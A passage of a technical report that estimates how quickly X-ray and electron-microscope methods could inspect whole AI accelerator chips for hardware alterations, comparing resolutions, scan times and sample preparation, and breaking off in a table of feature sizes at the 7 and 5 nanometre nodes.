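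The sample came from a commercial chip made at the 7 nanometre node. The three-dimensional image, published in 2024, had a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough for the team to study individual transistors. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today (2024). The scan covered 14,000 resolution elements (the smallest blocks distinguishable in the image) per second, 170 times the previous rate.

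At that rate, 40 hours gives about two billion elements. Each is a cube 4 nanometres wide, so together they fill about 130 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube about 5 micrometres on a side. Advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute. At 100 million per square millimetre, a disc 5 micrometres across holds about 2,000 transistors.

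The 2024 image is much sharper than the one from 2019 but covers at most a 64th of the area. The team scanned a pillar that they could turn in the beam, which avoided the missing views of laminography. The scan therefore does not show that a whole, flat chip could be imaged at a resolution of 4 nanometres. At a 61 degree tilt, the beam's path through the wiring is twice as long as the wiring is deep, which makes the depth-of-field problem worse.

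### After the Swiss upgrade

The 4-nanometre image came from the Swiss Light Source before the synchrotron closed for an upgrade. During the closure, one of its microscopes worked in Sweden from January 2024 to June 2025 (*Soft x-ray ptychography with SOPHIE*, 2025). The upgrade plan, *SLS-2*, predicted about 40 times as many coherent photons at the energies used for chips. That agrees with Physics Today's estimate that the 40-hour scan could in theory take an hour.

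The extra photons could also sharpen the images, but resolution improves only with the fourth root of the photon count. The fourth root of 40 is about 2.5, so a 40-hour scan might reach 1.6 nanometres instead of 4. At that resolution, even the generous version of the formula gives a depth of field of only about 70 nanometres. Extending that tenfold would give 0.7 micrometres, much less than the thickness of the 2024 pillar.

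Aidukas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method is still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They proposed saving time by using the regular structure of chips. Factories build chips in flat layers, so some viewing angles should be more informative than others, and the scan could use more of its photons at those angles. This would also lower the X-ray dose. Because the approach relies on the chip being regular, an inspector would want to know how well it detects irregularities.

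By 2026, the institute had fitted the chip-imaging beamline with a fast shutter to cope with the expected X-ray power and new optics designed for coherent beams. Holler describes both in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, but the chip image he cites is still the 4 nanometre one from before the upgrade.

Some of the Swiss researchers also worked on reconstruction software with a group in Hamburg. The usual procedure reconstructs each view separately and then combines the views, so errors in one view carry over into the volume. Gruen and colleagues instead reconstruct the volume directly from the diffraction patterns, which makes all the views consistent with a single object. Their chip was a commercial 40 nanometre microcontroller thinned from the back. Representing it as a grid of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) would have meant solving for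 32 billion unknown values. They used adjustable ellipsoids instead, which cut that number by a factor of 15.

The microcontroller scan had errors in its recorded stage positions. Even with corrected positions, the usual two-step procedure could not produce a usable volume, but the new software recovered the chip's structure. This could help inspection at less precise instruments. The software favours smooth regions and few ellipsoids, and it would be useful to know whether it could smooth away a small, unexpected feature.

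Other synchrotrons are catching up. Researchers at China's new High Energy Photon Source used mirrors to focus the beam and reached a resolution finer than 8 nanometres, according to *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026).

### How non-destructive is it?

Researchers call these methods non-destructive because the X-rays don't consume the sample, but preparing the sample often damages the chip. The team destroyed part of a chip to get each of the pillars it imaged in 2017 and 2024. The Paul Scherrer Institute acknowledges this and adds that researchers have to choose the spot before they have seen anything. If the change is elsewhere in the chip, they will miss it and will already have ruined the chip.

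Laminography avoids the cutting but still requires some preparation. In 2019 the researchers ground the silicon under the circuits down to 20 micrometres. The Opteron die that Principe's team thinned was originally 775 micrometres thick. At a 61-degree tilt, the beam would have to cross about 1,600 micrometres of silicon to get through a die like that, more than 50 times the beam's penetration depth. No realistic increase in source power would be enough at the same photon energy, although Physics World suggested that imaging a complete off-the-shelf chip would take a more powerful X-ray source. More energetic X-rays would penetrate further, but they interact less with fine wires, so the scan would need more photons to see the same details.

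X-rays can also damage the sample. The dose rises with the number of photons, so a 4 nanometre scan exposes each part of the chip to about 500 times as much radiation as a 19 nanometre scan of the same kind. Chips tolerate this better than most samples because they are mainly metals, silicon and oxide, but they can still deform. *Chip Scan* reports that a flat chip is much more stable than an isolated pillar, and that the reconstruction software can correct for small deformations.

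A chip can keep its shape during X-ray imaging and still stop working, because radiation leaves trapped charge in the insulating layers of its transistors, which changes the voltage at which they switch. Levi and Aeppli do not mention turning the scanned chip on again. Aidukas and colleagues call imaging an operating chip a "future possibility".

If a wire looks wrong in a laminography scan, the inspector can scan the same place again at a finer resolution or examine a different part of the chip, which is impossible once the layer has been polished away. But until somebody shows that a thinned and irradiated chip still works reliably, a buyer could not scan every chip in a batch and then use them. They would have to scan a sample, as they do with delayering.

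## Can X-ray inspection be done without a synchrotron?

Synchrotrons are scarce, and a company that wants a scan has to take its chip to one. That is awkward for the owner of a secret design and for a foundry tracing a fault, which needs an answer in about a day according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). Levine and colleagues expect synchrotrons to remain faster and produce sharper images, but argue that a laboratory instrument fits the security rules of governments and companies better.

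The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia National Laboratories have built an X-ray instrument that works without a synchrotron. It was funded by RAVEN, the intelligence programme that also funded much of the delayering research, and takes up about two square metres of floor. It appears in papers as NSENSE, TOMCAT or MINT. These are successive names for designs that work on the same principle, according to *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024).

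### Casting a magnified shadow

The instrument is a modified scanning electron microscope. The researchers coat the thinned back of a chip with a platinum film 100 nanometres thick and focus the electron beam on one point on the film. The electrons make the platinum give off X-rays in all directions. Some pass through the silicon and the circuit to a detector several centimetres away. Copper absorbs more X-rays than the insulator around it, so the detector records a shadow of the wiring.

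The X-rays spread out from the spot like light from a small lamp, so the shadow grows with distance and the instrument needs no lens. The magnification is

M = S<sub>D</sub> / S<sub>F</sub>

where S<sub>D</sub> is the distance from the spot to the detector and S<sub>F</sub> the distance from the spot to the feature. In the first version, which Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022), in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, describe, the detector was 75 millimetres from the spot and the circuit about 10 micrometres from it, which gave a magnification of about 7,300. A wire 160 nanometres wide cast a shadow 1.2 millimetres wide, enough to cover two of the detector's pixels.

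This is why the platinum sits on the chip. If the spot were a millimetre from the circuit, the detector would have to be more than 7 metres away for the same magnification, and hardly any X-rays would hit it.

To get a three-dimensional image, the researchers move the chip under the beam in small steps, then tilt it and repeat the scan. Software then calculates how strongly each small block of the chip absorbs X-rays. Unlike ptychography, this method does not need a coherent beam.

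### A small spot gives few X-rays

A source with no width would cast perfectly sharp shadows. If the source has width s, X-rays from its two sides pass the edge of a wire at slightly different angles, and the edge of the shadow smears over a width of s × (M − 1) on the detector. Dividing by M gives the blur as a distance on the chip:

blur = s × (1 − 1/M)

At a magnification of 7,300, the blur is almost equal to the width of the X-ray source spot. A spot 100 nanometres wide blurs the image by about 100 nanometres at the scale of the chip, and finer pixels or a more distant detector cannot remove that blur.

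The spot is also wider than the electron beam. In simulations by Nakamura and colleagues, an 80 nanometre beam spread to about 100 nanometres inside the platinum. Some electrons pass through the film and produce X-rays over a wider area in the silicon beneath. A thicker film would stop more electrons and produce more X-rays, but the beam would spread further inside it.

A smaller spot produces fewer X-rays because a narrower beam usually carries less current and a thinner film stops fewer electrons. Most of the X-rays miss the detector, which in the first version covered about one three-thousandth of the sphere around the spot. The beam current was 9 nanoamperes, or about 56 billion electrons a second, and roughly one electron in 50 million led to an X-ray that the software used.

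The image needs a lot of X-rays because each small piece of wire absorbs only a small fraction of them. At the energies the team used, copper 80 nanometres thick absorbs about 2 percent. A count of N X-rays varies by chance by about √N. The average reading in the first experiment was 244, so the random variation was about 6 percent, three times the effect of the copper. The wires became visible only when the software combined 2.6 million readings.

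The number of X-rays needed rises as the inverse fourth power of the resolution, r. Levine and colleagues add that a source's X-ray output typically falls at least as fast as the square of its width. Scan time therefore grows at least as fast as 1/r<sup>6</sup>, so the same machine would need at least 64 times as long to see details half as wide.

### The first images

The first detector was an array of 240 superconducting sensors, cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. The team held each sensor at the edge of superconductivity, where the heat from a single X-ray sharply changes its electrical resistance. The size of the change gives the X-ray's energy. The researchers measured the energy so that they could keep the X-rays characteristic of platinum and discard those from elsewhere.

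An early trial used three parallel niobium wires on two layers, each wire 2 micrometres wide. In *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*, Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2021) report that the software placed the wires to within about 200 nanometres of their true side-to-side positions but underestimated the gap between the layers.

The team then imaged part of a chip with copper wiring, made at the 130 nanometre node. They viewed it from 12 angles, at most one a day, because the refrigerator stayed cold enough for only about 18 hours at a time. The beam drifted relative to the chip by an average of 15 nanometres at each stop, so after every stop the team imaged a tungsten marker on the chip and corrected the position. The scan took 20 days, including about 240 hours of measurement.

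The result showed three wiring layers and three via layers, with features down to 160 nanometres, over an area of about 100 square micrometres. It agreed with the chip's design file, which the software had not used to produce it. Levine and colleagues knew of no earlier structure-by-structure check of this kind, although the Swiss and American team had already compared part of a 16 nanometre chip with its design file.

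The image also showed a lot of metal that was not in the file. Foundries fill the empty parts of each layer with small blocks of metal to keep the density even and help with polishing. On this chip the blocks were squares about 0.7 micrometres wide, repeating every 1.3 micrometres and placed no closer than about 0.9 micrometres to any wiring. At that spacing, an empty square millimetre of one layer would hold about 590,000 of them.

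A simple comparison with the designer's file would flag every square of fill as an addition. The foundry could supply a file that includes the fill, but the inspection is meant to check the foundry. The inspector could instead test whether each extra piece of metal follows the fill's regular pattern and touches no wire.

The superconducting sensors also provided unplanned evidence of what the lowest vias are made of. These vias were faint in the first reconstruction but became prominent when the team added lower-energy X-rays. Copper doesn't behave like this, so the vias are probably tungsten or tantalum. An inspector could use the same effect to check materials as well as shapes.

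The precise energy measurement turned out to be unnecessary for the copper wiring, however. X-rays with energies near platinum's gave essentially the same image, so a simpler detector with far more pixels might work. Nakamura and colleagues estimated that one commercial model would be about 850 times faster.

### A larger detector

Fonseca and colleagues fitted that model, a photon-counting detector of a type common at synchrotrons, and imaged the same circuit again.

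| | Superconducting detector | Photon-counting detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 240 | about 4.5 million |
| Distance from the spot | 75 millimetres | 256 millimetres |
| Magnification | about 7,300 | about 25,000 |
| Viewing angles | 12 | 7 |
| X-rays | about 1 billion | over 40 billion |
| Measurement time | about 240 hours | just over 10 hours |

The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube less than 11 micrometres wide. The team puts the overall gain at 800 times, based on 40 times as many X-rays in a twentieth of the time, which is close to the earlier estimate. When they reconstructed the circuit from less than two hours of the data, they saw no meaningful loss of resolution.

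Part of the gain in X-rays comes from counting a much wider range of energies. The 1 billion in the first experiment came from a narrow energy band in which copper stands out and 87 percent of the X-rays start in the platinum. More than 80 percent of the 40 billion had energies between 4 and 10 kiloelectronvolts. In the lower band that Nakamura's team examined, only about half came from the platinum, and copper stood out less. The larger detector also can't measure X-ray energies precisely enough to repeat the check on the vias.

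The detector is also wide enough to record X-rays crossing the chip over a range of 33.5 degrees without any tilting. Seven tilts extended this range to 78.5 degrees. A wider range helps because missing angles blur the image in depth, as they do in laminography. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that depth resolution is 1/sin(θ/2) times worse than side-to-side resolution, where θ is the total range. That makes it 3.5 times worse without tilting and 1.6 times worse with the seven tilts.

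The team gives the resolution as 75 to 80 nanometres. They split the data in two, reconstructed the circuit from each half, and found that the two versions agreed down to a scale of 77 nanometres. The sharpness of a wire's edge gave 82 nanometres. Two halves of one scan can share an error, such as a distortion due to the missing angles, so their agreement is better evidence of low noise than of accuracy. The team could also compare the image with the design file.

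Computing adds to the time. A reconstruction that treats the X-ray spot as a single point takes about an hour on a workstation. The reconstruction for the published images corrected for the spot's real size and took about 24 hours on a computer cluster, though the team says this correction wasn't essential.

Neither experiment included a deliberate change to the chip or the file. The experiments show that the instrument can reproduce a known circuit, but they give no rate of misses or false alarms to compare with the blue team's.

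### What the preparation does to the chip

The researchers polished the front of the chip and used an ion beam to strip the upper wiring layers, leaving six layers with a total thickness of 3.3 micrometres. They then glued the front to a sheet of glassy carbon for support and ground the silicon on the back down to about 8.5 micrometres. Finally, they added the tungsten markers and the platinum.

Nakamura and colleagues write that they didn't strictly need to remove the upper layers, but doing so made it faster to image the rest. An inspector who did the same would have to check those layers another way. The silicon has to be thin because its thickness sets the magnification. If the team had left the Opteron die at its original thickness of 775 micrometres, the magnification with the new detector would have been about 330, and each pixel would have covered about 230 nanometres of the chip.

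Szypryt and colleagues state that the chip "loses functionality" during this preparation. They still call the method non-destructive because an inspector can repeat the measurement, as in laminography. NIST said in a 2023 announcement that a manufacturer would examine only representative samples from a large batch.

### Commercial laboratory microscopes

Fonseca and colleagues write that commercial X-ray tomography tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. ZEISS, however, advertises a resolution down to 50 nanometres for its Xradia Ultra microscopes, which is also finer than the NIST result. NXCT, a British imaging facility, gives the resolution of one of these microscopes only as less than 100 nanometres in three dimensions (*Zeiss Xradia 810 Ultra*).

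The ZEISS instrument uses X-ray optics and X-rays of 5.4 kiloelectronvolts, which don't penetrate far. The Henry Royce Institute, a British materials research centre that has one, limits samples to about 100 micrometres across, and the sharpest mode shows an area only 16 micrometres wide. An inspector must therefore cut a small piece out of the chip, as the Swiss team did for its pillars. The NIST method leaves the die in one piece, so its main advantage is that the inspector can choose where to look.

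Speed is a problem for these tools too. *Correlative X-ray Nanotomography and FIB-SEM Microscopy for Hybrid Bond Failure Analysis*, a conference paper on the copper joints between stacked chips, used X-ray imaging with a resolution of 50 nanometres. It describes long scans as a limit on practical use and reports that machine learning made data collection four times faster. This approach may work for finding common faults, but someone looking for a rare alteration would want to know whether the software had learned to reproduce that kind of change.

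### How far this is from a modern chip

Szypryt and colleagues say the features of modern chips are about 10 nanometres or less, nearly eight times finer than the 77 nanometres that the NIST instrument has reached. By the fourth-power rule, seeing them would take about 3,500 times as many X-rays for the same volume. The spot would also have to be smaller, so the scan would take about 200,000 times as long. Even starting from the two-hour estimate, scanning a cube less than 11 micrometres wide would take about 48 years.

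A brighter electron source would help. Nakamura and colleagues note that modern sources can reach microampere currents, about a hundred times the current they used. If all of that current went into a spot of the same size, the 48 years would fall to about six months. In their next experiment, Fonseca and colleagues expect a better electron source and a chip with finer wiring to improve the resolution by a factor of two, which would bring it to about 40 nanometres.

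The wave spreading that limits depth of field in ptychography also blurs the shadows of features smaller than about 35 nanometres into fringes. Levine and colleagues give the smallest feature that casts a plain shadow as √(λz), where λ is the wavelength and z is the distance from the spot to the feature. This is 35 nanometres for a wavelength of 0.124 nanometres and a distance of 10 micrometres. For a 10 nanometre feature, the spot would have to be within 0.8 micrometres of it, which is less than the thickness of the six layers in the test. Software can allow for the spreading, and Levine has patented a way to do this, but the published images did not need it.

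To get much finer detail, the team proposes replacing the platinum film with tiny metal dots. The X-rays characteristic of a dot's metal would then come only from the dot, however wide the electron beam was. Dots of several metals could be used at once, because each metal emits X-rays at its own energies. Telling the metals apart would again require the superconducting sensors, and the team has designed a version with 3,000 of them. Each dot would also emit fewer X-rays than the film, because it contains much less metal than the film under a beam of the same width.

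## How long would a whole accelerator take, and what did RAVEN attempt?

An AI accelerator is much larger than any piece of chip in the inspection tests so far. In its white paper on the H100 accelerator, NVIDIA gives the full chip's area as 814 square millimetres and its transistor count as 80 billion. Rounded to 800 square millimetres, the chip's area is about 830 times the area that Puschner's team photographed on their 28 nanometre chip, and about 640,000 times the area of the disc that Holler's team scanned with X-rays in 2019.

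Newer accelerators have more silicon. NVIDIA's Rubin processor joins two dies in one package, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, so all the times for one die roughly double. The package also holds stacks of memory chips, which would need separate inspections.

### One electron microscope

Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28 nanometre chip, or 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope working day and night would need

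800 × 37.4 ≈ 30,000 hours ≈ 3.4 years

to photograph one layer of the accelerator. This leaves out preparation, breakdowns and repeat pictures. It also assumes that pixels of the same size would do, which is optimistic for a chip with finer features. Halving the pixel width would raise the figure to about 14 years.

The rate depends on more than feature size. The 65 nanometre chip took 12.4 hours per square millimetre and the 40 nanometre chip took 50.4, so the same calculation gives 1.1 years at the first rate and 4.6 years at the second.

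That one layer covers only the standard cells. If the accelerator had 24 layers, like the 45 nanometre module that Patel's team took apart, photographing them all would take 82 years.

With 42 microscopes, an inspector could photograph one layer in a month. The microscopes can't all look at the same die at once, so the inspector would have to cut the die into pieces, or strip several copies and photograph a different part of each. Using several copies is safe only if every die carries the same change, as it would if the foundry had altered the mask for all of them.

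People would also need time to review the results. The software raised 360 false alarms on the 28 nanometre chip, which scales to about 300,000 on a die of 800 square millimetres. At a minute each, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Dorschel's detector produced fewer false alarms on that chip, which would cut the review to about 1,500 hours. An accelerator packs more cells into each square millimetre, so the review could well take longer.

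### Many beams at once

A multi-beam microscope scans the sample with many electron beams side by side, each with its own detector. Nickell and Zeidler (2019), in *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, describe one that ZEISS, their employer, developed from earlier machines with 61 and 91 beams. They tried it on an already stripped graphics processor and recorded 1.7 billion pixels, each 5 nanometres wide, in 0.6 seconds.

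That picture covers about 0.0425 square millimetres, so imaging the whole accelerator would take about 18,800 pictures and 3.1 hours per layer.

This is about 9,500 times faster than the 2023 rate. Using 331 beams explains a factor of 331, so other differences must explain the remaining factor of nearly 30. The two teams may have used different pixel sizes, and each beam spent only about 0.12 microseconds on a pixel. The 36 hours probably also include time to move and refocus the microscope, which the 0.6 seconds do not. If each move took five seconds, the moves would add 26 hours per layer, and 24 layers would take about a month instead of three days.

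The short time per pixel makes the picture noisier, because it is formed from fewer electrons. Pixels of 5 nanometres may also be too wide, since at the 2 nanometre node, with a metal pitch of 22 nanometres, a wire would be only about two pixels across. Pixels 2 nanometres wide would raise the beam time to about 20 hours per layer, if the beams can focus that tightly and spend no longer on each pixel.

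At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer has 32 trillion pixels, or 32 terabytes at one byte per pixel. SAMSEM would have to process each layer as about 30 million tiles. Many computers could process the tiles in parallel, but that system would have to be built. The 2019 conference abstract *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* reports successful data processing for reverse engineering, but only in preliminary tests.

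Once imaging a layer takes only a day, it may no longer be the slowest step. The inspector still has to mill the whole die evenly to the next layer, check it and put it back under the microscope more than 20 times.

### X-rays at the 2019 rate

The disc that Holler and colleagues scanned in 60 hours was 40 micrometres across, so its area was 0.00126 square millimetres. If discs could cover the accelerator without gaps or overlaps, the sum would be

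(800 / 0.00126) × 60 ≈ 38 million hours ≈ 4,400 years.

The X-ray time covers every wiring layer, because each scan captures the full depth of the wiring, while the electron microscope's 3.4 years covers only one layer. The X-ray time is still more than 50 times as long as the 82 years the electron microscope would take for 24 layers.

Holler and colleagues hoped for a 10,000-fold gain in usable photons. They expected a factor of 100 from brighter synchrotrons of a type pioneered in Sweden, 10 from mirrors that pass a wider band of wavelengths, and 10 from focusing with curved mirrors instead of the usual patterned discs. With the full gain, and if the scan sped up in proportion, the 4,400 years would shrink to about 160 days. The Swiss upgrade alone, with its predicted factor of 40, would cut the time to about 110 years.

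The scan probably wouldn't speed up in proportion. To collect the disc's 1.4 million diffraction patterns 10,000 times faster, in 22 seconds, the detector would have to record about 64,000 a second while the stage moved the chip to a new position for each one. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a detector at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago that recorded 500 a second. A wider beam would reduce the number of patterns needed, because each would cover more of the chip.

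The coarse scan from 2019 also suggests that photons are not the only limit on speed. At a resolution of 500 nanometres, it was about 140 times faster per unit of area than the fine scan. By the fourth-power rule, it needed only about one photon for every 490,000 in the fine scan, so something else must have limited its speed.

The team's own forecast is more cautious than the 160 days. With the full gain in photons, they expected to inspect one square millimetre at a resolution of 50 nanometres in less than 30 hours. At that rate, 800 square millimetres would take up to 2.7 years. The resolution would also be much coarser than the one used for the 2019 disc.

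The die may also be too large to scan in one mounting. The Swiss instrument can cover at most 12 by 12 millimetres by joining scans together, according to *LamNI*, a paper describing it. A square die of 800 square millimetres is about 28 millimetres on a side, so the operator would have to mount it in nine positions or cut it up.

### The same sum at 4 nanometres

One way to estimate the time at a resolution of 4 nanometres is to start from the 2019 scan and apply the fourth-power rule, which raises the estimate from 4,400 years to about 2.2 million. The hoped-for 10,000-fold gain in speed would reduce this to about 220 years.

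The other way is to start from the 4 nanometre scan of 2024, which covered 14,000 resolution elements a second. If the accelerator's circuitry is 5 micrometres deep, it contains about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cubes 4 nanometres wide, which would take about 140,000 years to scan at that rate. The 40-fold gain predicted for the Swiss upgrade would cut that to about 3,500 years.

The second estimate starts about 15 times lower, probably in large part because the Swiss team had improved its instrument by then. But it also assumes that a flat die would scan as well as a narrow pillar. By either estimate, X-rays can't image a whole accelerator at this resolution in a useful time.

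### Fewer X-ray angles

The time an X-ray scan takes is roughly proportional to the number of angles, so several groups have tried to use fewer. Kang and colleagues scanned part of a 16 nanometre chip at 349 angles, trained a neural network on one portion of the result, and used it to reconstruct another portion from 29 angles.

*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, which Kang also led, describes a method that uses a neural network without training it on other images. The network starts from random noise and generates a three-dimensional volume. The software calculates the X-ray views that volume would produce, compares them with the measured ones, and adjusts the network until they agree. The researchers used this method to cut the number of angles from 2,000 to 125.

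The scan times below are for the X-ray measurement alone. The last column applies each rate to 800 square millimetres.

| Scan | Angles | Area (square micrometres) | Scan time | Whole die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss disc, 2019 | 2,872 | 1,257 | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Swiss, published 2023 | 2,000 | 1,001 | 11.1 hours | 1,000 years |
| Same, fewer angles | 125 | 1,001 | 42 minutes | 63 years |
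| Argonne, published 2023 | 349 | 2,339 | 12.5 hours | 490 years |
| Same, fewer angles | 29 | 2,339 | about 1 hour | 41 years |

The 2023 scans are less detailed than the 2019 disc scan. The Swiss scan has voxels 27 nanometres wide, compared with 13 in 2019. Kang and colleagues report 14-nanometre voxels for the Argonne images, but only after using another neural network to double the sharpness of the measured views.

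With a twelfth of the angles and the same exposure at each, the chip receives a twelfth of the X-rays. By the fourth-power rule, the finest visible detail should then be nearly twice as wide. The networks compensate for the lost detail with assumptions about what chips look like. Kang and colleagues say that theirs would need retraining for a chip with significantly different patterns, such as wires at 45 degrees.

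Neither experiment included a deliberate change. The researchers scored their results against their own scans taken from more angles and left out the layers where even those scans were ambiguous. The scores therefore show how well the networks reproduce ordinary wiring.

Computing can take longer than scanning. Turning the 12.5 hours of Argonne data into two-dimensional views took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. At that rate, a whole accelerator would take the same processors about 14,000 years. Using the trained network, Kang and colleagues cut the combined scanning and computing time for a strip 4.48 by 93.2 micrometres from 68 hours to 38 minutes, including 26 minutes for one computing step. An inspector can buy more processors, but synchrotron time is harder to get.

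Another way to save time is to keep the sample turning while the detector records, instead of stopping at every angle. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026) predicts that this could cut a full scan on its setup from about four hours to 30 minutes. The equipment then has to stay stable throughout, and the researchers saw noticeable drift during long scans.

### Looking closely at only part of the chip

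An inspector can also scan the whole die coarsely, then rescan selected areas at a finer resolution. *EVHA* recommends this for electron microscopes because much of the data in a full fine scan has no value. If the coarse scan uses pixels four times as wide, it takes a sixteenth of the time. If 5 percent of the die then needs a fine scan, the total is about 11 percent of the original time, which reduces the 3.4 years per layer to about 140 days.

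*SPARSE* (2026) describes software that does this for metals and other materials, though not for chips. It divides the area into sections. While the microscope quickly scans one section, the software searches the previous one for interesting features, which the microscope then rescans. The user adjusts the focus and other settings at three corners, and the software interpolates the rest. That should work on a flat, evenly polished surface, but a thinned die may not be flat enough.

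The weakness of a two-stage scan is that the first stage determines what the second one examines. A cell that looks like its neighbour at high resolution will also look like it at low resolution, so the software would not rescan it.

Even a coarse X-ray scan of the accelerator, at a resolution of 500 nanometres, would take about 30 years at the 2019 rate. At that resolution, the average cell on the 28 nanometre chip would be less than two blocks wide. Fonseca and colleagues write that the semiconductor industry has no great options for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

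Software can help an operator find the right place sooner. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne used live X-ray images to choose where to scan next and found the boundary between two regions of a chip. The researchers had told it what to find, which an inspector looking for an unknown change can't do.

The design file is a better guide. It lists every filler cell, so the inspector can aim the fine scan where an attacker would have had room to add circuitry. It also shows where the look-alike cells are. These made up only 0.7 percent of the cells on the 28 nanometre chip, so the inspector could reserve the slow, dopant-sensitive imaging for them.

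At the same density, that 0.7 percent would come to about 8 million cells on the accelerator, and at one second per cell the microscope would need about three months. The cells would be about 10 micrometres apart on average, so a microscope that can steer its beam to several of them without moving the stage would save much of that time.

Holler and colleagues suggest using the design file differently, to help reconstruct the image from fewer X-ray views. But this partly assumes that the chip matches its design, which is what the inspector wants to check.

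The inspector could instead do a fine scan of a random 5 percent of the die. This has a 5 percent chance of covering a single small change, and about a 40 percent chance of covering at least one of ten scattered changes. If an altered mask put the same change on every die, the inspector could cover the whole design by scanning a different 5 percent of each of 20 dies. The total scanning time is the same as for one whole die, but 20 microscopes can share the work.

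### RAVEN

RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) was a project of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. DiBattista and colleagues, who milled 10 nanometre chips from the back, credit RAVEN with supporting a substantial part of their work. In their acknowledgment, they describe its focus as the full analysis of 10 nanometre chips, using a new scanning argon ion tool, a ZEISS multi-beam microscope, and custom software for taking and stitching the images.

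That choice of equipment fits the sums, since a single-beam microscope would need years per layer however good the milling was.

In its acknowledgment, DiBattista's team doesn't give the number of beams. In 2019 ZEISS sold models with 61 and 91 beams. If they scan at the same speed per beam as the 331-beam version, an 800 square millimetre die would take about 17 hours of beam time per layer with 61 beams and about 11 hours with 91.

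The team's published images don't test the speed. The stitched picture of the lowest wiring layer measures 64 by 50 micrometres, which is less than a tenth of the area the 331-beam machine photographs in 0.6 seconds and about 1/250,000 of an accelerator's area.

The faster version of the X-ray instrument that RAVEN funded at NIST and Sandia scanned about 360 square micrometres of circuitry, six layers deep, in 10 hours. Scanning a whole accelerator to the same depth would take about 2,500 years, or 500 if two hours of data are enough for each area of that size. At a resolution of 77 nanometres, this instrument is better suited to checking a chosen spot than to searching a whole die.

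IARPA may have supported the work on synchrotron images under RAVEN. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography* acknowledges an IARPA contract but doesn't name the programme.

The acknowledgment from DiBattista's team gives no speed or area target, dates, list of participants or final result, so it doesn't show whether anyone in the programme took a whole 10 nanometre chip from its package to a complete netlist, or how long that took.

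## Do the methods work at 5 and 3 nanometres?

RAVEN's teams worked on 10 nanometre chips, which are two or three generations older than today's AI accelerators. Transistors and wires have shrunk since then, though by less than the node names suggest. Whether an instrument can still resolve them depends on their real sizes, and foundries publish few of those.

### The sizes behind the names

In 2022 TSMC presented two papers on its 3 nanometre processes. Jones (2023), in *IEDM 2022*, complained that one gave only the gate pitch and the other only the smallest metal pitch. Outsiders learn the rest when somebody cuts open a finished chip. Angstronomics, in *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, used the scale bars on two electron microscope images of an Apple phone processor to measure the 5 nanometre node's gates, fins and cells.

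The table combines those measurements with the 3 nanometre figures from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). N7, N5 and N3E are TSMC processes at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres. The N7 fin pitch is the range WikiChip gives for 7 nanometre processes in general.

| Size in nanometres | N7 | N5 | N3E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 | 51 | 48 |
| Smallest metal pitch | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Finest wire, if half the pitch | 20 | 14 | 11.5 |
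| Fin pitch | 30s | 28 | 26 |
| Height of a dense standard cell | 240 | 210 | 143 |

Metal pitch fell by more than 40 percent over these two steps, but gate pitch fell by only 16 percent. Fin widths and layer thicknesses are harder to find. Fins at these nodes are roughly 6 nanometres wide, and fine wires are usually about twice as tall as they are wide, so the lowest wiring layer at N5 is probably around 28 nanometres thick.

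One node name can cover several processes. WikiChip Fuse treats TSMC's 3 nanometre processes N3B and N3E as separate lineages with different design rules, so an inspector would need separate reference pictures for each. The first of these, N3B, has a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, which agrees with the 6 nanometre reduction from N5 that James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. But an N3E memory cell is the same size as an N5 one, so the large memory blocks on an accelerator should be no harder to see.

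Accelerators may also use larger cells than the densest ones in the table. Angstronomics calculates that N5's taller cells, which are 280 nanometres high with a gate pitch of 57 nanometres, hold 92 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 138 million for the dense cells. NVIDIA's figures for the H100 give an average of about 98 million, but this is only weak evidence of which cells it uses, because a chip's average density also depends on its memory and empty space.

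At N5, a two-input NAND gate, one of the smaller cells, is three gate pitches wide and covers about 0.05 square micrometres in the taller version and 0.03 in the dense one. The average cell on the 28 nanometre chip that Puschner's team photographed covers 0.65. A speck of dust one micrometre across would cover about one average cell on that chip, or two dozen dense NAND gates at N5.

### How many resolution elements a feature needs

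To show parallel wires, an image needs at least one resolution element for each wire and one for each gap. With only one, noise in a single element can make a wire look broken or two wires look joined, so inspectors need more than the minimum. The Swiss team's 2017 image of an Intel processor had about three elements across its narrowest lines, and NIST's images had about two across the narrowest features of its 130 nanometre chip.

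The next table gives the width of each feature divided by the resolution that each method has demonstrated. The electron microscope column uses the 5 nanometre pixel size of the 331-beam machine as its resolution. The actual resolution may be coarser, because a blurred beam can spread one detail over several pixels.

| Feature and width | NIST X-rays, 77 nm | X-ray laminography, 19 nm | X-ray scan of a pillar, 4 nm | Electron microscope, 5 nm pixels |
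|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest N7 wire, 20 nm | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Finest N5 wire, 14 nm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
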